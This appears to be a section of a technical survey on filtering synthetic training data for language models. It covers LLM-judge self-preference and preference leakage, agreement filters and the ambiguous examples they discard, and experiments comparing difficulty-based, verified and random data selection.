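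Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces judges' self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length first. In tests by Yang and colleagues, asking for an explanation sometimes increased self-preference slightly. More reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on IFEval either. GPT-5's self-preference ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, a difference well within the margin of error.

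Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that a small judge trained on a stronger model's evaluations also learns to prefer that model's responses. A developer who replaces GPT-4 with a cheaper judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts may therefore largely retain GPT-4's preferences. The paper proposes using an additional model without this bias when training the judge.

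### Preference leakage

A judge's preference for familiar text can also bias its scores for other models, including ones it has never judged before. Preference leakage occurs when a student model learns the style of the model that generated its training data, and a judge related to that generator then scores the student too highly. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways the generator and judge can be related: they can be the same model, one can be descended from the other (through further training or training on its outputs), or they can belong to the same model family.

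In their main experiment, Li and colleagues used the same models to generate training data and to judge the students trained on it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a separate copy of each student model on each set of responses. The students were base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, because the instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from another model's text. The three original models judged the students against one another on questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

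Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$ against the student of the other model. Let $m_i$ be the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$, which are the win rates that the student's own teacher and the other judge give it. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i)-m_i}{m_i}+\frac{W(j,j)-m_j}{m_j}\right).$$

For example, if each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. The table shows the average scores over the two sets of questions.

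| Models used as both generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 27.9% is large. If the two students were about equally good on average, each judge would have given its own student roughly 64% of the wins, while the other judge would have given that student 36%, so the choice of judge would decide which student appeared better.

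All the large scores involve Gemini, and the effect is almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. Those two judges could still be biased, because the score measures only how far two judges disagree about the same students. It would also be close to zero if both rewarded the same superficial traits.

Li and colleagues found that leakage increased with the share of generated data in the training set and was greatest in the smallest student models. They suggest that small models mainly pick up features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting, and that a related judge rewards these features.

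### Inflated evaluation and biased selection

Preference leakage is a fault in evaluation. The student models in this experiment trained on responses to all the sampled prompts, without a judge filtering them. The results therefore show that a related judge can overrate a student, but not that the student learned less than it would have from other data.

Biased selection changes the training data. If a pipeline kept the winner of each comparison between two models' answers, Yi's answers would win about 50% of their comparisons with a Yi judge and 42% with the others, based on the support figures above and ignoring ties. Given the same answers, the Yi judge would therefore produce a dataset with noticeably more of Yi's style than the other judges would.

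If one model writes all the examples, the judge can't favor them over another model's. Self-preference then mainly causes it to pass too many wrong answers, especially to questions it can't answer itself. A preference for familiar text can still change the mix of examples that pass, because some of the model's outputs are more typical of it than others. A good answer in a rare dialect or an unusual programming style might score lower than an ordinary one.

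Using the same judge to select training data and evaluate the trained model can hide the judge's bias. The model learns to produce text the judge prefers, and the judge then gives that text higher scores. A rise in the score could reflect better answers, a closer match to the judge's preferences, or both.

Selecting by a judge can still improve results. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* discusses systems that use a judge to rank search results or improve generated answers. Human assessors confirmed that the results were better. The article argues against evaluating such systems with the same judge afterwards. A developer can therefore keep a useful filter despite its self-preference, as long as people, executable tests or an unrelated judge measure the result.

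### The case for familiar responses

A preference for familiar text may even be useful if the text is familiar to the student, the model that will learn from the data. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) argues that a student learns better from responses it is already likely to generate. Its method collects responses to each instruction from several models and keeps the one to which the student assigns the highest probability.

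This may work for two reasons. When two correct solutions differ only in wording and layout, a student that trains on the less familiar one has to use part of its training to learn an unfamiliar style. An unlikely response may also rely on steps or facts that the student doesn't know, so the student learns to reproduce the conclusion without the reasoning. The summarisation experiment by Feng and colleagues is consistent with this, since Llama-2 improved by training on the summaries of its own that were most predictable to it.

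In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) scored each candidate example by how much including it in the prompt helped a model with related instructions. Selecting data by this score worked better than existing methods when the training set had to be small. Harder examples tended to help less with related instructions. This evidence is indirect because difficulty is not the same as unfamiliarity, but it suggests that the examples a model finds hard are not necessarily the most valuable.

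None of this justifies a filter that discards all unfamiliar text. A perplexity threshold can remove whole prompts, which choosing the most familiar of several responses does not do. Text like the art installation page that Sachdeva and colleagues describe would be among the first removed.

The argument for familiar responses has also been tested least on rare cases. A student may give a common misconception a higher probability than any correct response to an unusual prompt. The most familiar response would then be the misconception, unless a verifier had already removed it. Even if all the candidates are correct, the most familiar one may leave out the unusual step that the student most needs to learn. Average scores would not reveal either problem, because rare prompts contribute little to them. A fair test would train one student on the most familiar correct responses and another on randomly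 chosen correct ones, with the same prompts and correctness check, and report the results on rare prompts separately.

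## Filters that require agreement, and the ambiguous examples they remove

Any single judge has biases, so many developers keep an example only if several judges agree on it. This catches mistakes that one judge would miss, but it also removes examples on which competent judges can reasonably disagree, even when nothing is wrong with the examples.

### How agreement filters work

A majority filter has several judges assess each example separately and keeps the example if more than half of them accept it. A unanimous filter keeps it only if they all do. A self-consistency filter has a single model answer the same question several times and keeps the question if the answers match.

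Suppose three judges decide independently, and each accepts a clear, correct example with probability 0.95, a sound but ambiguous one with probability 0.6, and a faulty one with probability 0.2. If each judge accepts an example with probability $p$, all three accept it with probability $p^3$, and at least two accept it with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$.

| Rule | Clear examples kept | Ambiguous examples kept | Faulty examples kept |
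|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 95% | 60% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 99% | 65% | 10% |
| All three | 86% | 22% | 1% |

If half the sound examples were clear and half ambiguous, ambiguous ones would make up only 20% of those that passed a unanimous vote. Under a majority vote they would make up 39%, the same as with a single judge, and half as many faulty examples would pass as with a single judge. But a majority vote can also remove more ambiguous examples than a single judge, because it moves acceptance rates away from one half. An example that each judge accepts 40% of the time would pass only 35% of the time.

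Real judges' verdicts are correlated, partly because related models have similar preferences. If the three judges give one common verdict half the time and vote independently otherwise, requiring unanimity keeps 90% of the clear examples, 41% of the ambiguous ones and 10% of the faulty ones. The correlation makes the unanimous filter less biased against ambiguous examples but much worse at removing faulty ones.

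More judges help less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models, each with three different prompts, check labels on product data for Amazon. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.36. With $n$ judges and an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes, which is 2.6 for these 21 judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.8. Different models were more useful than different prompts: three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

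A self-consistency filter can test for ambiguity directly. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) had a small model write questions together with answers. The model then solved each question again without seeing its earlier answer, and also solved a paraphrase. The filter kept the question only if all three answers matched. If rewording a question changes the answer, the question probably has more than one reading.

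This filter raised the model's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 42.7% to 45.4%. A further filter discarded questions that the model being trained answered correctly on every attempt, which raised the score to 47.7%. The results don't show how many of the rejected questions were ambiguous rather than wrong. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that an error the model makes consistently still passes.

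How much such strict filtering helps also depends on how the model is trained. With both filters off, Sick and colleagues replaced three quarters of the answers with wrong ones. A model trained to imitate the answers lost 5.7 points, while one trained with their own method lost 1.9. The loss was smaller because their method gives the answer only to a second copy of the model, which guides the one in training and may be only partly influenced by a bad answer.

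### The trade-off between losing good data and keeping bad data

In the classic comparison of voting rules, *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) split a dataset into four parts. They trained three kinds of classifier on three of the parts, used each classifier to predict the labels in the fourth, and repeated this until every example had three predictions. A prediction that differed from the given label counted as a vote to discard the example.

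Brodley and Friedl's majority filter discarded an example if at least two of three classifiers voted against it. Their "consensus" filter discarded it only if all three did, which makes it the most lenient of the voting rules. Consensus filters in today's pipelines instead keep an example only if the vote for it is unanimous. This is the strictest rule, and Brodley and Friedl did not test it.

In one dataset, the task was to classify land as forest, grassland and so on from satellite measurements. Brodley and Friedl switched some labels between classes that experts often confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland. The table shows the results when they switched 14% of all labels. The accuracies are for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. It scored 87.3% before they switched any labels.

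| Filter | Good examples discarded | Mislabelled examples kept | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 76.5% |
| Consensus | 7% | 42% | 82.8% |
| Majority | 20% | 18% | 85.0% |

The majority filter gave a better classifier than the consensus filter, although it discarded nearly three times as many good examples. With no added errors, filtering made no significant difference on this dataset. Brodley and Friedl concluded that keeping bad data usually did more harm than losing good data. They recommended the majority filter when data is plentiful and the consensus filter when it is scarce.

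The land data had already been through a strict agreement filter. It came from places where three existing maps gave the same label, which make up only about 20% of the Earth's land surface. Since the test data came from the same places, the accuracy figures don't show how well any of the classifiers would have done on land where the maps disagreed.

Another of Brodley and Friedl's datasets shows that an agreement filter can discard nearly all of a class when labels are subjective. People had rated days in an Australian bushfire region from 1 (no fire) to 8 (severe fire). The majority filter kept 84% of the days without a fire but only 5% of the days with one, about 49 out of 972, so days with a fire fell from 28% of the data to 2%. They suspect that the ratings were too subjective, or the weather measurements too uninformative, for any classifier to distinguish the levels.

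Accuracy nevertheless rose, from 62.0% to 70.6% for a decision tree. About 70% of the test days had no fire, so a classifier could reach that accuracy by almost never predicting one. Judged by overall accuracy alone, the filter would have looked successful.

### Why people disagree

Whether it is safe to discard disputed examples depends on why annotators disagreed. If some were careless, the majority is probably right and discarding the examples loses little. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had compared or scored two responses to the same prompt. Their definition of disagreement excludes cases where people had only slight preferences. By that definition, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

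They identified ten sources of disagreement. A pair can have more than one, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
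| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one case, the prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a database server. One response described what such a server does, while the other imitated one by showing a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

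Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements reflect individual preferences or unclear prompts rather than annotators' mistakes. This figure is approximate because it comes from small samples that the researchers labelled themselves, with only moderate agreement about the causes. The conclusion matters for filtering because extra votes cancel out random errors but not differences in preference. If 60% of people prefer short answers, the split will stay near 60% even with a thousand more annotators.

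Standard reward models are usually trained on the majority's choice, and their scores mostly don't show this split. Ideally, the reward gap between two responses would be small when people are divided. For one reward model trained on HelpSteer2, the average gap was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and some the other. Using small gaps to identify the divided pairs worked slightly worse than chance, even with reward models trained on every annotator's label. A filter that drops pairs with a small reward gap will therefore not reliably find the divided ones.

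Language-model judges have the same problem. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where people disagreed and in 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed on a winner. For prompts with several possible meanings, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several of those meanings and 6.94 to responses that asked the user what they meant.

Agreement among judges is thus a poor guide to agreement among people. An agreement filter will tend to remove contested examples if the judges have different tastes, but if they share a taste, it may keep those examples and systematically favour one side. Nothing in the dataset would then show that many people prefer the other response.

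Human-labelled datasets can lose disputed examples too. The public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to obtain the individual ratings from its creators to study those pairs.

### Ambiguous examples and unfamiliar data

There is some evidence that ambiguous examples help a model with data unlike its training set. It begins with Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), who in *Dataset Cartography* recorded how a classifier's predictions changed over the course of training. Let $p_e$ be the probability that the model gives to an example's correct label after the $e$-th of $E$ passes through the data. They defined confidence and variability as the mean and standard deviation of these probabilities:

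$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\mu)^2}.$$

Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples easy to learn if they have high confidence and low variability, hard to learn if they have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous if they have high variability. "Ambiguous" here means that the model's predictions fluctuate, not that people disagree, although some of these examples were also difficult for people.

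They then trained new models on a third of WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which the model must work out which of two people or things a blank refers to. For the unfamiliar test, they used WSC, an older and independently written set of similar problems.

| Training data | Familiar test | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
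| Hardest third to learn | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

The model trained on the most ambiguous third did better than the one trained on the full dataset on the unfamiliar test, and nearly as well on the familiar one. Results on three other datasets were similar. An agreement filter based on repeated runs of one model would tend to remove the ambiguous examples and keep the confident ones, and training on the confident third produced the worst model in the table.

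But ambiguous examples alone were not enough. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on less than a quarter of WinoGrande, keeping only the most ambiguous examples, training failed altogether. Replacing some of them with easy examples fixed this but lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar test. Hard-to-learn examples often had wrong labels, which supports removing at least some of them. A small follow-up, *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (2022), also found that training sets with many ambiguous examples and few hard-to-learn ones generally did very well on unfamiliar data.

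These experiments trained classifiers on examples with one official label each, whereas a language model that writes free text has to learn a range of acceptable continuations. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports that the more evenly probability is spread over possible next words, the harder the distribution is to learn. Removing ambiguous examples might therefore make training easier but leave the model worse at cases where several answers are plausible. Neither that paper nor the classifier experiments tested an agreement filter on a language model's training data, so it remains uncertain whether keeping ambiguous examples there helps.

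Some of these examples may be missing before any filter runs. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) applied the same measures to data that Gemma 27B generated from a prompt that mentioned difficulty. For sentiment classification, the pattern of easy, hard and ambiguous examples was similar to that in human data. For a task in which one text can express several emotions, the generated data had no hard-to-learn examples.

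### Agreement filters on generated data

The best evidence for agreement filters on generated data comes from comparisons with human judgments. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) generated pairs of customer-service conversations for testing judges. They instructed an agent to perform badly, acceptably or well on one criterion, such as friendliness, and labelled the conversation with the better instructions "better". The filter kept a pair only if two models, Nemotron and then GPT-oss-120B, both picked that conversation without seeing the instructions.

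Three people also judged each of 150 pairs. The label matched the majority judgment in 73.3% of all pairs and in 84.6% of the 104 pairs that passed both models. The judges rated their confidence from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain), and the average was only slightly higher for the pairs that passed (1.51) than for all pairs (1.49). By these measures, the filter improved the labels without making the data much easier, but the sample was too small to detect a difference in confidence of less than about 0.2 between kept and removed pairs.

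Filtering changed the mix of pairs. Across all the pairs that Chang and colleagues generated, 72% of those contrasting a bad conversation with a good one passed, compared with 53% of those contrasting a bad one with an acceptable one. Pass rates also differed by criterion. Chang and colleagues' counts for the 150 pairs allow the kind of audit described earlier, which compares acceptance rates among sound examples only, here those whose label matches the human majority.

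| Criterion | All pairs kept | Correctly labelled pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 84% (42 of 50) | 87% (39 of 45) |
| Task resolution | 72% (36 of 50) | 82% (28 of 34) |
| Communication clarity | 52% (26 of 50) | 68% (21 of 31) |

The filter was probably biased against clarity, but less than the raw rates suggest, since more of the clarity pairs were mislabeled. The numbers are small, and the three people split two to one on almost half of the pairs.

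Adding GPT-oss-120B helped very little. It removed ten pairs that Nemotron had passed, and people agreed with the original label on eight of them. Chang and colleagues made up for some of the losses by generating a new pair whenever the filter rejected one, up to twice per task. They ended up with a pair for 95% of the friendliness tasks and 84% of the clarity tasks.

The labels in SynthAVE are more factual. Each label records whether a product description supports a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicts it or leaves it open. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the generated label automatically if it matched the majority of their 21 judges, which happened for 11,310 of 12,726 products. An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels, 300 on which the judges were split and 100 on which they were unanimous. The expert overturned 12 (3%), all from the split group.

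Unanimity was therefore the more accurate rule, but all 21 judges agreed on only 36% of the products, while the majority matched the generated label on 89%. Requiring unanimity would have discarded more than half of the data to remove an error rate of a few percent.

A pipeline from Apple discards disputed examples in a setting where they may matter most. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, generated up to a million user requests to train a small classifier that detects unsafe ones. Several models judged each request safe or unsafe, and the filter dropped any request without a majority. It also dropped requests whose label the judges confidently contradicted, and requests labelled unsafe that the judges did not recognise as unsafe, regardless of their confidence.

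This rule is stricter with requests labelled unsafe than with those labelled safe. It would remove safe requests wrongly labelled unsafe, but also subtle unsafe requests that the judges missed, which are the most useful for training a new classifier. The team had asked human testers to write borderline requests as starting points for the generated data, so the filter may have undone some of that work. Ilin and colleagues give no separate results for this filter. A different cleaning method, which removed examples with unusually high training loss, improved the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) on all four test sets, but slightly reduced its ability to rank requests by risk on two of them.

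### Alternatives to discarding

Scarinci and colleagues had an expert decide each of the 1,416 products on which the judges' majority contradicted the generated label, rather than discarding them. The generated label was right in 470 cases, so discarding every dispute would have removed 470 correct labels along with 946 wrong ones. Apart from the audit, the expert had to review only 11% of the data. This works well when a question has a definite answer that someone knows, but an expert's judgment on a matter of taste is just one more opinion.

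Another option is to keep the spread of people's labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts both the average reward $\mu$ of a response and its variance $\sigma^2$ across people. The difference between the rewards of responses A and B then follows a normal distribution,

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B\right),$$

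where $\rho$ allows for people rating similar responses alike. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie. Training adjusts the model until the predicted shares of people who prefer A, prefer B or call a tie match the real ones.

For example, suppose A's average advantage is 1. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of people prefer A and almost nobody prefers B. If the standard deviation is 2, the model predicts 60% for A and 23% for B. An ordinary reward model would treat these cases alike.

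The new model predicted which response people preferred as accurately as an ordinary one, and it was better at finding pairs on which people were divided. Given one divided and one undivided pair, it ranked the divided one as more disputed 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Guessing would give 50%, so it is still a weak detector. The method also needs several human ratings per example during training. Votes from language-model judges are a doubtful substitute because judges often pick a clear winner when people are divided.

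A developer can also handle disputed examples according to the cause of the dispute. If a question is unclear, the developer may rewrite it or train the model to ask what the user means. If the question is clear but people want different things, rewriting won't help, and the developer has to decide whether to represent several views or adopt one policy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used another of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests, and then read them. In 42% the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and in 16% the prompt was unclear. They recommend removing such prompts from benchmarks that assume one response is better. That assumption is a sound reason to remove examples from a test, but not necessarily from training data.

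Part of this sorting could be automated. If a judge changes its answer when a question is paraphrased, the wording is probably at fault. If each judge is consistent but different judges give different answers, the question may be contested or just hard enough that some judges get it wrong. Telling a contested question from a hard one still requires a known answer or a person who can work one out.

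## Training experiments with instruction and reasoning data

A change in a dataset's make-up matters only if it changes a model trained on that dataset. Most experiments that test for this effect use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses, and a few use reinforcement learning.

### What a fair comparison needs

A simple test would be to train one model on all the generated data and another on only the examples that pass the filter. These datasets differ in size as well as content, so the test also needs a third model, trained on a random sample of the unfiltered data that is the same size as the filtered set. All the data should come from the same source, because changing the source can affect scores more than changing the filter. In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found a gap of 17 points between models trained on the best and worst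 sources of programming questions. The scores should also be split by task difficulty, since a model can improve on average while getting worse at the hardest tasks.

A developer can test whether a filter discards useful examples by also training a model on the rejects, ideally after removing the faulty ones. Diddee and Ippolito (2024) came close to this in *Chasing Random*. They applied four selection methods to four instruction datasets, then sampled only from the examples that none of the methods had chosen. Models trained on these samples did worse than the others in most evaluations, which is evidence that selection methods do pick out useful data. However, examples rejected by all four methods are a poorer group than the rejects of a single filter, and Diddee and Ippolito did not separate the sound examples from the faulty ones.

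Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, isolated the effect of the difficulty of training examples. Their model has to translate texts using the exact terms in a glossary. They call a training example hard if the model gets at least one of those terms wrong without seeing the glossary. The hard and easy examples came from the same collection and passed the same quality checks. Liao and Melero trained six models on 76,000 examples each, changing only the share of hard ones.

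The model trained with no hard examples used the right term 78.7% of the time, and the one trained with only hard examples did so 89.9% of the time. Training on a set that was one-quarter hard examples gave 71% of that gain. A random sample came within 1.3 points of the all-hard set because the collection already had many hard examples. A filter that kept only easy examples, although all of them were sound, would therefore have lowered accuracy by about ten points compared with random selection.

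The effect is probably unusually large in this task. A model can get an easy example right without reading the glossary, so the example teaches it nothing about using one. Liao and Melero expect similar results for style guides and other instructions that the model would often have satisfied anyway.

### Selecting harder questions and longer answers

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on building datasets for reasoning. In each one, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples, usually with answers from DeepSeek-R1. In one group of experiments, they varied only the rule for choosing questions. For programming, the best rule was to keep the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult. For mathematics and science, it was to keep the questions to which a model gave the longest answers. Compared with choosing questions at random, these rules improved average scores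 by about 4% for mathematics and 6% for programming.

These gains may be slightly too high, because Guha and colleagues picked the best of many rules using the same benchmarks they used to measure the gain. The comparison by Kordi and colleagues also showed that answer length is a doubtful measure of difficulty. Long answers could instead help by giving the model more reasoning to imitate.

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) also found an advantage for long examples, but in only one of two models. They grouped about a million examples by similarity and selected by length within each group. Llama3-8B trained on 10,000 examples selected this way scored 56.2 on average, compared with 51.6 to 54.0 for five random samples. Qwen2-7B, a stronger model, did no better with this selection than with random samples.

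A result for software agents supports dropping easy problems. Song and colleagues compared two training sets drawn from successful trajectories. A model trained on a random sample resolved 54.2% of its test problems. Leaving out problems on which every attempt had the same outcome raised this to 57.8%. They attribute the gain to verified, high-quality trajectories, but both sets contained only successes. Problems that no attempt solved had no successful trajectories, so the rule removed only problems that every attempt solved. The gain therefore seems to come from the difficulty of the remaining problems rather than the correctness of the trajectories.

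### Hard examples that do harm

Some models learn less when their training data includes hard examples. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with small models on the MATH competition problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained either on all five difficulty levels or only on levels 1 to 3. The version trained only on levels 1 to 3 scored 29.0% on level 4 problems, compared with 24.9% for the version trained on all five, and it also did better on level 5.

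This experiment has both controls that most others lack, a random sample of equal size and scores for each level. The random sample gave a worse model than the full dataset, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the gain. The full dataset also contained all the easy problems, which suggests that the hard ones harmed the model. One possible reason is that a weak model solves very hard problems mostly by luck, and training then rewards the faulty reasoning behind the lucky answers.

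Removing the hard problems improved a 3-billion-parameter model's score on level 4 but lowered its score on level 1 from 75.8% to 70.9%. An average over all the levels would have hidden both changes.

The best difficulty may therefore lie in the middle. In *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026), a study of reasoning about images and text, training on 1,000 examples chosen with a moderate difficulty threshold gave better results than training on 1,000 random, easy or very hard ones. The moderately difficult examples also gave better results than random ones for two models from other families, although a Qwen model had scored the difficulty.

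The exact definition of difficulty may matter less than expected. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compares two similar definitions. One removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other removed 27.6%, but after five training runs with each, accuracy differed by less than one point. The experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size, so it doesn't show that the definitions are equally good.

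### Strict verification

*Terminal-Universe* tests verification separately on easier tasks, which involve one codebase, and harder tasks, which require an agent to change one codebase using information from another. Qwen3.7-Max attempted every task, and an agent wrote tests for the results. The developers then trained Qwen3.5-27B either on all the attempts or only on those that passed. Before this training, the model scored 46.2 on the benchmark.

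| Tasks | Attempts that passed | Training examples, all and passed | Score with all | Score with passed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One codebase | 72.3% | 35,100 and 25,400 | 56.0 | 56.4 |
| Two codebases | 49.2% | 7,100 and 3,500 | 53.2 | 55.4 |

Each score is an average over six test runs and is uncertain by roughly one point, so the gain of 0.4 could easily be chance, while the gain of 2.2 is suggestive. The experiment did not include a random sample of 3,500 unfiltered attempts for comparison. A model trained on such a sample would probably have scored lower than one trained on all 7,100, so comparing against the full set is more likely to understate the filter's benefit than to exaggerate it.

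The filter probably helped more on the harder tasks because about half of the attempts at them had failed. But the attempts that passed were presumably on the easier of the hard tasks, and the scores are not split in a way that would show whether the model did worse on the hardest ones.

The same experiment also gives some evidence that hard examples help. Training on the 3,500 verified attempts on two codebases raised the score almost as much as training on the 25,400 on one, although each attempt was only about 50% longer. Adding the 3,500 to the larger set raised the score from 56.4 to 58.4.

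Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, tested difficulty and verification together. They used reinforcement learning to train a model that answers questions by searching through several documents. To make new questions, they first ran the model five times on each existing question and scored it by

$$\text{score} = \text{mean}(F_1) - \text{variance}(F_1),$$

where $F_1$ measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. They took the 10,000 questions with the lowest scores, which the model answered badly or inconsistently, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a different question from the same documents.

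Gemini then answered each new question twice, once from the right documents and once from 40 documents that a simple keyword search had returned. Goel and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers were similar enough. This removed questions with no clear answer, but also sound questions whose documents are hard to find by keyword. They removed the second group on purpose, because the model would have to use the same search tool in training.

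Leaving out either step made the model worse. Without verification, it learned less from the hard questions. When the new questions were based on randomly chosen questions, training became unstable after about 300 steps. Goel and colleagues show these results only as training curves, so the size of each effect is hard to judge.

They do split their main results by the number of reasoning steps. On MuSiQue, the dataset they trained on, adding the new questions raised the share of questions answered correctly at least once in eight attempts from 44.8% to 46.0%. The gain came from the harder questions, with the share rising from 36.1% to 40.9% for three-step questions and from 33.7% to 35.1% for four-step questions, while it fell from 53.8% to 52.6% for two-step questions.

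Guha and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from verifying answers. They generated 63,200 answers, applied one of several filters, and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. For mathematics data, the average score was 40.0 when a GPT model verified the answers and 41.6 with a random half. On the mathematics benchmarks alone, the scores were 61.4 and 64.8. Some filters did better for programming and science, but none clearly beat training on all 63,200 answers, so the final dataset has no answer filter.

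Training on all the answers uses twice as much data as training on a filtered set, so that comparison puts the filters at a disadvantage. The random half is a fair control, and verification did worse than it on mathematics. The verifier may have rejected correct answers to hard questions along with the wrong ones. Acceptance rates by difficulty would help to test this, but Guha and colleagues did not report them. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that even simple answer-matching rules can reject a correct answer written in an equivalent form.

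A verifier can also pass examples that harm training. If a model never solves a problem, developers sometimes show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. According to *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), training on such reasoning sharply lowers accuracy, because the model justifies the given answer instead of working it out. The final answers are all correct, so a verifier that checks them removes none of these examples.

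### Comparisons with random selection

Many selection methods do no better than choosing at random. Diddee and Ippolito tested selection methods with between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Only one method consistently beat random selection when a judge compared the resulting models' answers. Another ranked first of four on one dataset with 5,000 examples and last with 10,000. Scoring the 52,000 Alpaca examples with one method also cost about $111 in rented computing time, while training on all of them cost about $16.

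Xia and colleagues tested six selection methods on two larger datasets, one of over a million examples and one of about 440,000. No method was significantly better than random selection, and the largest lead over the best of five random samples was about one point. Some methods were much worse. Qwen2-7B scored 55% on school arithmetic when trained on the examples with the highest loss, compared with more than 81% for every random sample.

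Part of the problem is that a difficulty score can select for something else. A popular one, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), compares how well a model predicts an answer $A$ with and without its question $Q$:

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{loss}(A \mid Q)}{\text{loss}(A)}.$$

A high IFD score means the instruction hardly helps the model predict the response. Xia and colleagues found that selecting by IFD mostly picked very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens, while selecting by loss favoured long responses.

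In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to a pool of 5.8 million examples. The table shows some of their results from training Llama 2 7B on 326,000 examples selected from the pool. They drew the random sample equally from each source where possible.

| Selection method | School arithmetic | Reading comprehension | Open-ended chat | Average of seven tests |
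|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.8 | 87.9 | 43.2 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 10.5 | 80.3 | 5.6 | 36.6 |
| Highest IFD | 21.8 | 17.0 | 57.4 | 35.7 |
| RDS+ | 35.2 | 89.0 | 45.6 | 50.9 |

A developer who tested only chat would have chosen IFD, and would have missed the collapse in reading comprehension.

RDS+ was one of only two methods that beat the random sample. It selects examples for their similarity to a small set from the target tasks, as measured by the model's internal representations, rather than for their difficulty. Its success depends on that set. When Ivison and colleagues used prompts from a chat benchmark instead, Llama 2's average score hardly changed, but the later Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.3, compared with 74.7 with random selection.

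*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing training examples for a particular task. Gradient-based methods, which estimate how training on an example would change the model, often did best with small training sets. With up to 10,000 examples, random samples frequently matched or beat popular methods.

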